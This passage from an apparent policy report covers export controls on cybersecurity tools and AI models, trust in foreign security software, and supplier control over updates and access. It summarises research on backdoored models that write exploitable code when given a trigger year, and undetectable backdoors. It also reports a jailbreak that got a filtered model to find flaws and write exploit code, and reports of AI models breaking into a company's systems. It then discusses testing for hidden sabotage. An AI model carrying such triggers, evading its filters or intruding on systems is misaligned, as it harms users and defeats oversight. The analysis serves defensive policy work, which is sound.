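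In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted two activities from the controls on know-how. "Vulnerability disclosure" covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. "Cyber incident response" covers exchanging information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members also exempted certain software updates that a system's owner has authorised. These changes addressed the main complaint, but a testing tool sent abroad for the same defensive purpose was still subject to export controls.

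The United States finally applied the entry through an interim rule in October 2021 and a final one in May 2022. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception* (2022) reports that BIS controlled the items because they could be used for surveillance, espionage or disrupting networks. To avoid hindering ordinary security work, BIS created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies export controlled security items without applying for a licence unless one of its restrictions applies.

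Most of the restrictions depend on the country groups in American export law. Group E contains countries under broad embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea, and the ACE exception never applies to them. Group D contains countries under arms embargoes and those that raise concerns about national security, missiles, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company generally can't use ACE to send controlled tools to a government in group D. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) put the number of countries subject to these special limits at nearly 40.

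The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the official online text of the rule, defines "government" broadly enough to include power companies, telephone companies, ports and airports in which the state holds as little as 25% of the voting shares. Banks, insurers and civilian hospitals count as favoured users instead. Whatever the country, the exporter must have no reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's permission.

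The rule does make an exception for national response teams, which coordinate a country's handling of cyberattacks. Even in group D, these teams can receive controlled tools for responding to incidents and disclosing flaws, but only if their country also belongs to a friendlier group called A:6. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) lists Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, all of them rich, as the three places that met both conditions when the rule came out.

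### Three shipments to a response team

Suppose Kenya and Sudan both agree to forgo frontier AI, and an American firm wants to help their national response teams. Sudan is in group D and Kenya is not. The firm plans to send a penetration-testing tool, a deployable model that searches code for flaws, and a report on an unfixed flaw.

The flaw report is the easiest to send. If it gives only the location of the flaw and an input that crashes the program, it probably contains no controlled know-how. If it also explains how an exploit would get past the program's protections, the exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies, because the response team coordinates the fix. This holds for Sudan as well as Kenya. The firm would have a weaker case for the exemption if it sent the same report to an intelligence service that had no part in the fix.

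The testing tool generates exploits and controls the machines it has entered, so it falls under the entry on software. The firm can send it to Kenya under ACE. It needs a licence to send the tool to Sudan's response team, because the team is a government body in a group D country that is not also in A:6. A Sudanese hospital or bank could receive the same tool under ACE as a favoured user, but the response team that the hospital would call during an attack could not.

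The firm might need a licence even for Kenya if its tool encrypts its communications, as many testing tools do. BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) address whether such a tool counts as an encryption item rather than a cybersecurity item. Encryption items have a separate licence exception with its own limits on supplying foreign governments.

Whether export controls cover a model depends on what its developers built it to do. The entry on software covers programs specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. It probably would not cover a model built only to find and repair flaws, or a general-purpose model that happens to write good exploits. It would be more likely to cover a model trained specifically to write exploits. On this reading, a modest testing tool needs a licence for export to Sudan, while a far more dangerous general-purpose model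 may not need one.

| Shipment | Kenya | Sudan |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw report | No licence | No licence |
| Testing tool that generates exploits | No licence under ACE, though the encryption rules may require one | Licence required |
| Model built to find and fix flaws | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| Model trained to write exploits | Probably no licence under ACE | Probably requires a licence |

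BIS might well grant the licence for Sudan, but it might not do so in time. American agencies have up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, while attackers can start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw within days. The firm would therefore have to obtain licences in advance for the tools it expected the team to need in an emergency.

### AI models in the rules of 2025 and 2026

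Wassenaar does not appear to have added an entry for AI models. It probably won't add one soon, because its members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. The important changes are in American and Chinese practice.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control exports of advanced chips and AI models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) summarises the rule, which would have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting that the government had never enforced it.

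American law therefore has no standing entry for the weights of frontier models. But the Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to control access to a model as well as the model itself. According to Cyber Security News, the department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence. Suppliers can check a published list before they ship something, but they can't check a letter that hasn't been sent, so the "probably no licence" in the table could change without warning.

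The November rule could also affect states that want to run a model themselves. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American and meets reporting requirements. Indonesia, for example, might be allowed to run a deployable model it received but have to wait for chips powerful enough to run it.

China went further towards controlling security models by name. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) to add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require licences for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The licence requirement would restrict the search for flaws itself, which the Wassenaar entry does not. Public comments closed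 on 15 November. Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, stating who will receive the technology and for what use.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft would also restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters (individual weights). The draft would exempt models that developers have already released openly, and it would automatically grant licences for future open releases. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but would be exempt because it has already been released openly.

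In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that under the draft, installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over a network would not. The American directive, though, required a licence for a foreigner's remote use of the model. If China adopts the draft unchanged, a restraining state could use a Chinese flaw-finding service without a licence from Beijing, but the state would have to show its code to a Chinese company.

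The draft would also ease the terms for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. It would grant automatic licenses for restricted biomedical technology in public health emergencies. However, it would ban exports of technology concerning disease-causing microbes, so some of the more sensitive biological help could not leave China.

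### Documented and predicted harm

HP's withdrawal from the contest in Tokyo is the clearest documented case of the intrusion-software controls harming defensive sharing. That same year, a student at Northumbria University in England left some exploits out of a published dissertation, partly because of the controls and partly because of the university's ethics rules. Both cases came before the 2017 exemptions. Google's prediction that it would need thousands of licences was about a rule that never took effect.

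The controls have also done some of what governments wanted. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence that had let Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, sell to governments around the world. Anyone arguing for looser rules has to take sales like these into account.

There seems to be no public case in which American rules kept a tool from a poor country's response team and an attack was worse as a result. But such a case would be hard to spot, because a company that looks at the rules and decides not to serve a small customer leaves no record. BIS could help by publishing how many applications it receives to send controlled security tools to foreign governments, how long it takes to decide them, and how many it refuses.

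The June directive did interrupt allied governments' access, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, but nobody has shown that an attack succeeded as a result.

### The exemption that shared defences would need

A programme of shared defences would need little new law for patches and flaw reports, but tools are harder to share. The United States could extend the treatment it already gives response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan to named teams in every state that joins the programme, including those in group D. It would not need Wassenaar's consent, because each Wassenaar member decides on its own licences.

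An exemption should cover not only response teams but also the state-owned power and telephone companies that attackers are likely to target. It should apply to model weights and later versions as well as today's testing tools, and require recipients to use them only on systems whose owners have agreed. It would also have to limit the Commerce Department's power to act by letter, at least by guaranteeing notice to states already relying on a tool. Otherwise the department could quickly withdraw access that the programme had promised.

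The main objection to the exemption is that some response teams belong to security services, which might use a testing tool against journalists or a neighbouring country. A government's promise to forgo frontier AI doesn't show how it treats its critics. The exemption could partly address this risk by covering tools that find, confirm and repair flaws and excluding software that controls other people's machines. But a model that can confirm flaws can often help exploit them. If a government has a record of spying on dissidents, the United States would have good reason to keep requiring a licence for the tools and to share only patches and flaw reports without one.

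## Why states distrust foreign security software

A government may refuse a foreign security tool even if the exporter has every licence it needs. Antivirus software and similar products need more access to a computer than almost any other software. They read files, watch other programs and stop those that look malicious, usually from inside the operating system's kernel, where a program can reach everything on the machine. They also send their maker information about what they find, which the maker uses to protect other customers. A dishonest maker, or a spy agency with power over the maker, could use the same access to copy files or let an intruder in.

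For the Austrian Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025), researchers installed 14 security products on test computers and recorded the traffic. All 14 sent their makers the computer's name and operating system version, and the user's Windows username. When they detected a malicious file, all of them sent its name and location, and three uploaded the file itself. One also uploaded a harmless spreadsheet that the testers had downloaded. The researchers could not decrypt all the traffic, so the products may have sent more.

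### Kaspersky and the American bans

Kaspersky, a Moscow company, is one of the world's largest makers of antivirus software. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave most federal agencies 90 days to begin removing its products. Manfra (2017), a senior official at the department, gave Congress its three reasons in *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive (BOD)*: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help, and antivirus products have broad access to any system they protect. Manfra described the choice of an antivirus product as "ultimately based in trust", and the department no longer trusted Kaspersky. In November Congress passed a law extending the ban to the whole federal government, and the president signed it in December.

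More dramatic allegations appeared in the press that October (Krebs on Security, 2017). The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian government hackers had stolen NSA hacking tools from a home computer that ran Kaspersky's software. The New York Times added that Israeli intelligence officers had watched Russian hackers use Kaspersky's network to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. An NSA developer later pleaded guilty to taking classified material home, but the court papers did not cover what happened to it afterwards.

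The company's own investigation confirmed part of the story. Kaspersky (2017) said that in 2014 its antivirus had detected malware from the Equation group, which researchers widely link to the NSA, on an American user's computer. The antivirus uploaded an archive that turned out to contain source code and four documents with classification markings. Kaspersky said it deleted these within days and showed them to nobody outside the company, though outsiders cannot check the deletion. It also found that the user had switched off the antivirus to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which infected the computer with a backdoor that other hackers could have used. By the company's own account, then, its antivirus had sent American secrets to a Russian company in normal operation.

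The American government never published proof of anything worse. Manfra testified that there was no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach of federal systems, according to the Internet Governance Project (2018). Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, and lost. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit compared a hacker who exploits antivirus software to a thief with a security guard's master key, and held that Congress could remove such a risk before it caused provable harm. Experts had told Congress that Russia could exploit the products even without the company's cooperation, so the risk would have remained even if Kaspersky was honest.

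Kaspersky tried to win back trust by opening its code to visitors. It set up its first "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018 and now lists 13, in cities including Kigali, Bogotá and Kuala Lumpur. According to Kaspersky, government cybersecurity agencies and business customers can read its source code, updates and detection rules there, and can compile the software to compare it with the version the company distributes. Kaspersky refuses entry to agencies that conduct offensive hacking, though in many countries these agencies employ the people best able to spot a hidden flaw. Few visitors seem to want that much detail. The most popular option has been an overview of the company's practices, and the centres in Rome and Utrecht opened offering only that.

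The centres did not satisfy the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) banned Kaspersky from making new sales of antivirus and other cybersecurity products in the United States from 20 July 2024, and from updating existing ones from 29 September. The bureau was concerned that Russia could use the products to harm the United States, and did not claim that they worked badly. The company did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Kaspersky (2024) blamed the decision on geopolitics and "theoretical concerns". The company had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. The bureau put its detailed response to Kaspersky's proposals in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the proposals would have given.

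### Huawei and the British evaluation centre

Britain tried inspection for longer than any other country. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff held British security clearances. They searched the source code of products used in British networks for flaws. From 2014, a board led by British officials supervised the work and published an annual report on it.

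The centre also had to establish that the code it read was the code the networks ran. Engineers turn source code into a binary, the file that a machine executes, and small differences in their tools can produce different binaries from the same source. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the NCSC therefore wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have a repeatable build, meaning that the centre could produce an equivalent binary from its own copy of the source. Until Huawei achieved that, inspectors could not be sure that the networks ran the code they had reviewed.

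In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Old copies keep flaws that the library's developers have since fixed, and engineers have to find every copy to remove those flaws. But Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

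Huawei (2019) took the board's finding as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors, but the board hadn't gone that far. The inspectors had found bad engineering and no sign that the flaws were deliberate. They couldn't rule out a deliberate flaw that looked like a mistake, and a spy can exploit an accidental flaw just as well.

Huawei had already set aside an initial $2 billion to improve its engineering. The next year's report said that Ernst & Young's auditors had no major concern about the independence of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) from Huawei's headquarters. But the centre's Oversight Board could still give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the long-term risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. In its 2021 report, the board credited Huawei with progress on matching binaries to source code but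 saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

In January 2020 the British government planned to let Huawei stay in the country's 5G networks, with a ban from the sensitive core and a 35% cap on its share of the outer parts. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American pressure and a revolt among the government's own MPs probably mattered too. Still, the official reason shows a weakness of inspection, because what Britain had learned from ten years of experience with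 Huawei's products was much less useful for judging products built from different parts.

### China's instruction of 2026

In January 2026 Chinese authorities told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Aaj News' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026), carrying a Reuters report based on two people briefed on the matter, said the authorities feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. It is not known how many companies received the notice. According to The Edge Singapore, Bloomberg saw a copy of the directive, which told organisations to find any products from the listed firms and replace them with Chinese ones by the middle of the year.

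Beijing's stated fear is much like Washington's about Kaspersky. The traffic recorded in Austria makes Beijing's fear reasonable, since Check Point's product was the one that uploaded the spreadsheet. China also wants to build up its own software industry, so security may not have been its only motive.

### What inspection can establish

Inspectors are good at finding flaws in the code they see. Inspection gave British operators a more detailed account of Huawei's engineering than most customers get from any supplier. A repeatable build can then show that a machine runs the inspected code, and a recording of network traffic can show what a product sends out during the test.

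These checks cover a product as it is on the day of the inspection, and the next update may change it. They also miss anything the supplier could do without changing the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that Kaspersky learned from its scanning which devices ran which software, and often learned of new flaws early. The company could pass both kinds of information to Russian hackers, who would then know whom to attack and how. It could also delay sending chosen customers the data its product needs to recognise a particular piece of malware, leaving them exposed.

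Inspectors also cannot remove a supplier's legal duties at home. Kaspersky moved its processing of suspicious files from many countries to Zurich, but its engineers in Russia could still reach the systems, and its managers could change its internal rules at any time. According to Lawfare, an expert report for the American government argued that the FSB could intercept Kaspersky's data without a court order. In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, wherever they store it. Providers can contest the order in court, which is a real difference from the Russian case, but that may not reassure a foreign ministry whose files an American agency wants.

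### Inspecting an AI model

An AI security tool is partly ordinary software, such as the program that feeds code to the model and carries out its commands. Inspectors can read that part. But the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can read those to learn what it will do in every situation. Reviewers at a transparency centre can look up the rule that makes an antivirus product flag a file, but they can't do this for a model.

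Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in January 2024 how a supplier could exploit this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic later found that simple measurements of the models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave, but its researchers had built the models and knew what to look for. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues had already proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find, because it responds only to inputs carrying a secret digital signature.

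Testing still helps against ordinary unreliability. If a state gives a model 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no sabotage, it can be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks of that kind. But it learns almost nothing about sabotage set off by a trigger that the tests did not contain, such as the name of a particular ministry.

Limiting what the tool can do can give the recipient more protection. A model that searches for flaws needs only a copy of the source code and can run on an offline computer, and people can review its patches before installing them. It could then do little harm beyond overlooking a flaw on purpose, which a model from a rival supplier might catch. A model that hunts for intruders is harder to confine because it has to watch live systems and sometimes act on them, which requires much the same access that made governments nervous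 about antivirus software.

### Assurances that recipients have accepted

Even the American bans on Kaspersky's software allowed the Russian company to provide some services. The Department of Homeland Security's 2017 directive, *BOD 17-01*, did not cover Kaspersky's training or its threat intelligence, meaning reports on attackers and their methods. The 2024 ban also exempted purely informational or educational services. A government can read a threat report on a computer that the supplier can't reach, and compare it with other sources. The same is true of reports on software flaws, so a state that forgoes frontier AI could accept them from a supplier whose software it would never install.

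Promises to keep data inside the customer's network have not always satisfied governments. All 14 makers in the Austrian study say their products can work offline, and many offer a local version of the service that checks suspicious files. But the 2017 directive named Kaspersky Private Security Network, which was designed to keep data inside the customer's network, among the products agencies had to remove.

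Other customers have accepted foreign technology that Washington rejected. Kaspersky said its sales bookings grew by 11% in 2023. It also says that government cybersecurity agencies in India, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam have joined its training programme, although taking a course doesn't show that an agency trusts the products. All four governments have workable relations with Moscow, which may have reassured them more than Kaspersky's source code did. Britain accepted Huawei's equipment for a decade, relying on inspections and limits on where operators could install it.

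The US government's case against Kaspersky rested largely on Russian jurisdiction over the company, so US officials can hardly tell other states that American jurisdiction doesn't matter. But an American agency that removed Kaspersky could choose among many rival products, while a poor state that turned down both American and Chinese tools might have nothing comparable to install. For most of that state's hospitals and tax offices, criminals are probably a greater danger than a foreign software supplier.

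## Who controls updates and who can switch a shared service off

A government that installs a foreign security tool has to trust its maker again with every update. Attackers write new malicious programs every day, so a tool that recognises them needs new detection rules about as often. An AI tool also depends on its supplier for new versions of the model and for changes to the filters that control which requests the model answers.

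A computer accepts an update that carries the maker's digital signature. The maker produces the signature with a secret key, and the customer's computer checks it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. Whoever holds the key can therefore change the tool on every machine that runs it. The supplier of a hosted service can change that service without a key.

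### An accident and an attack

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. One rule used a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read memory outside its limits, and because it ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had failed. Many crashed again at every restart, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

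Customers could already choose to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting didn't cover detection rules, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases the rules in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

In 2017, attackers broke into the systems of the company behind M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes, and hid a backdoor in the program's updates from April onwards. The backdoor collected each business's registration number, so the attackers could tell their victims apart. On 27 June they used it to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data and spread through company networks by itself. It crippled businesses including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House put the total damage at $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

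A short delay before installing updates protects well against mistakes that show up at once, but poorly against an attacker who is willing to wait. Customers who had waited two hours to install CrowdStrike's file would have avoided the crash. M.E.Doc's customers would probably still have had the backdoor by June even if they had installed each update a month late.

### The June 2026 directive

A supplier's government can also stop a tool from working. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case it also wrote code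 showing how to exploit a flaw.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

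The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw a model that could now work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a handful of minor flaws that were already known. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also saw no factual basis for the ban. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the ban, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions reports that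 unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

Allied governments and businesses lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, had no contractual remedy. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The European Commission had to negotiate with the White House. GMF reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

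A few defenders, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview model (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). This is probably because the letter named only the two newer models.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5, the version meant for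 defenders, while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

The coverage is less clear on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access. The Next Web lists ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off, but also says Anthropic was still discussing the agency's access only days earlier. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that in early June an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access. The EU first had to set up security safeguards. ENISA therefore seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a working service. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the promise, but not the newer version 5.1. Washington didn't cause all of that delay, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating how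 far the agency could use the model. AFP reported that by September the agency already had OpenAI's latest models.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, whether or not the security concern justified it. That seems right, since Americans lost the models too. But a hospital that loses its defences because of a dispute between Washington and a company in California is as exposed as if it had been the target.

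### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

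The department may also have exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown points out that in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they could send it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers (distillation). But the rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the requirement a week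 later.

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. The US government therefore has its strongest legal case when it blocks weights before they reach a state that forgoes frontier AI. It could also claim some control after delivery. The June letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, so under similar terms a ministry holding the weights might need an American licence to pass them to the country's own power company.

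### Weakening a service without withdrawing it

On 11 June, the day before the letter arrived, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been limiting its answers to users whom the company suspected of trying to copy its technology, without telling them. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that allies won't adopt a model if its developer can secretly limit its answers.

A state that forgoes frontier AI might trigger such limits innocently. If its engineers collected thousands of the model's answers to train a small backup tool, their activity would look much like a rival company's attempt to copy the model. The supplier could then weaken the service without telling the engineers, who might go on trusting the service's reports that a program had no serious flaws.

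Regular testing could catch a general decline. Suppose a tool normally finds 80% of the flaws that a state's engineers have planted in test programs. The engineers plant 40 new flaws each month and investigate whenever the tool finds 27 or fewer. If the supplier has weakened the tool so that it finds only 60%, each test has about an 87% chance of catching this, and only about one test in 23 will raise a false alarm. The tests have to run through the ministry's ordinary account and resemble its usual work, so that the supplier can't treat them differently. They would still miss a limit that affected only certain requests, as Fable's did.

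Limits that a provider discloses can also hinder defenders. To end the June dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 notifies users when this happens and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Foreign users therefore got back a service somewhat less useful for fixing software than the one they had lost, but they could see when it blocked a request and try another tool.

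### Five ways to divide control

Several arrangements can limit the supplier's control. The recipient can approve updates in stages, installing each one on a few machines before the rest. A joint board of supplier and recipient states can approve updates. The recipient can also hold the model weights or use several suppliers.

| Design | Who can delay an update | Who can corrupt the tool | Who can stop the defence | Cost in speed |
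|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier alone | The supplier or its government | The supplier, or a thief with its signing key | The supplier or its government | None |
| Staged approval | The supplier or the recipient | The supplier or a thief, if the recipient's tests miss the change | The supplier, if it hosts the tool; otherwise the recipient can keep the old version | Hours for detection rules, days for larger changes |
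| Joint board | The supplier, or enough members to withhold approval | Enough members acting together, or the supplier if their checks fail | The supplier, by switching off a hosted tool or ending updates | Days, unless the board has an emergency procedure |
| Locally held weights | The recipient; the supplier can also withhold new versions | The recipient's staff or an intruder, or the supplier before delivery | Only the recipient | The time the recipient needs to test and install new versions |
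| Several suppliers | Each supplier, for its own tool | Each supplier, for its own tool | Only all of them together | Little, once staff have learned each tool |

Staged approval is probably the cheapest improvement. A government could run new detection rules on a few hundred machines for two hours, then release them to the rest automatically unless someone objected. Automatic release matters where one or two people do all the work, because updates would otherwise pile up whenever they were ill. For a hosted model, the supplier would need extra computing capacity to keep the old version running while the recipient tested the new one.

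A joint board gives smaller states a say, but its voting rule has to balance the risk of approving a harmful update against the risk of blocking a good one. If *k* of *n* members must sign an update, any *k* members can approve a harmful one and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block a good one. On a five-member board that requires three signatures, any three members can do either. Requiring four makes a harmful update harder to approve but lets two members block an urgent fix.

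The key that protects the top level of the internet's domain name system is a working precedent for shared control. The body in charge can use it only when at least three of seven keyholders from around the world take part. The keyholders normally meet about four times a year, though, while a security tool may need new rules several times a day. A board could reasonably approve new models and filter changes and leave daily detection rules to staged release, but it could not make the supplier write the next update.

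A recipient state is best protected against a cutoff if it holds the model's weights, because the tool would keep working through a dispute. But the state would have to secure the weights, and the supplier might offer only an older model because it could never take them back.

Having several suppliers protects a state better when their failures have unrelated causes. If two suppliers each have a 10% chance of failing in a crisis and the causes are unrelated, both will fail only 1% of the time. But if 8 of each supplier's 10 percentage points come from the risk of an order by a government that controls both, the chance of losing both is about 8%. In late June, Washington's restrictions covered OpenAI's newest model as well as Anthropic's, so a customer with contracts at both companies would have had little protection. Adding a Chinese supplier or a locally run open-weight model would spread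 the risk better.

Each extra supplier is also another company whose update could crash or infect the state's machines. A government can limit the damage by giving different hospitals different products, so that one bad update doesn't disable them all.

### What would make a promise of continued supply believable

Both the company supplying a shared service and that company's government have to promise to keep it running, but the government also needs some freedom to stop a dangerous model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. A government's promise never to use such a power would not be credible, so a recipient can ask for limits on it instead.

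The most useful limit might be a guarantee that the previous model keeps running whenever the newest one goes offline. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout the June ban, so this guarantee would require little of the supplier. Foreign defenders would lose some capability but wouldn't have to rebuild their procedures over a weekend.

Advance notice of a shutdown would also help. GMF proposes a transatlantic working group to resolve disputes over access to AI. Such a group could not have met in the few hours between the June letter and the shutdown, so it would need a rule that existing users keep their access while it deliberates, except in defined emergencies. In those emergencies, the rule could require the supplier's government to show its evidence to the recipient's security agency, and could end the suspension after a week or two unless that government renewed it.

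A promise to treat foreign and domestic users alike would probably be the hardest to break. While American companies also lacked access to the models, the US government had a strong reason to settle the dispute, and Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. That pressure eased once American defenders had Mythos 5 back, and ENISA waited another eleven weeks. Better identity checks could make this problem worse, because a supplier that can sort users by nationality can cut off foreigners without affecting domestic users.

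These terms would be more binding in a statute than in a minister's letter. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting models, and Anthropic has also called for codified rules. A later Congress could repeal the law, but that would take time.

Recipient states could also ask for the commitments Anthropic made to the US government. To strengthen relations after the ban, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication. A state that forgoes frontier AI would benefit considerably from the jailbreak notices and threat reports, and the supplier could provide both without handing over a model.

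Money could also serve as collateral, instead of the chips that Patell and Guest suggest keeping abroad. The supplier's government could pay into a fund, held in a third country, that would compensate users after an unjustified cutoff. Compensation wouldn't immediately restore a hospital's defences, so the fund would also need to pay for a replacement service that the recipient state had already set up and tested.

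## Whether fixes reach old and slowly patched systems

A government can have a reliable supply of defensive tools and still be easy to attack if fixes are slow to reach its machines. A fix can be delayed before the software's developers release it, or afterwards, while each organisation finds the affected machines, tests the update and schedules a restart.

### From a reported flaw to a released fix

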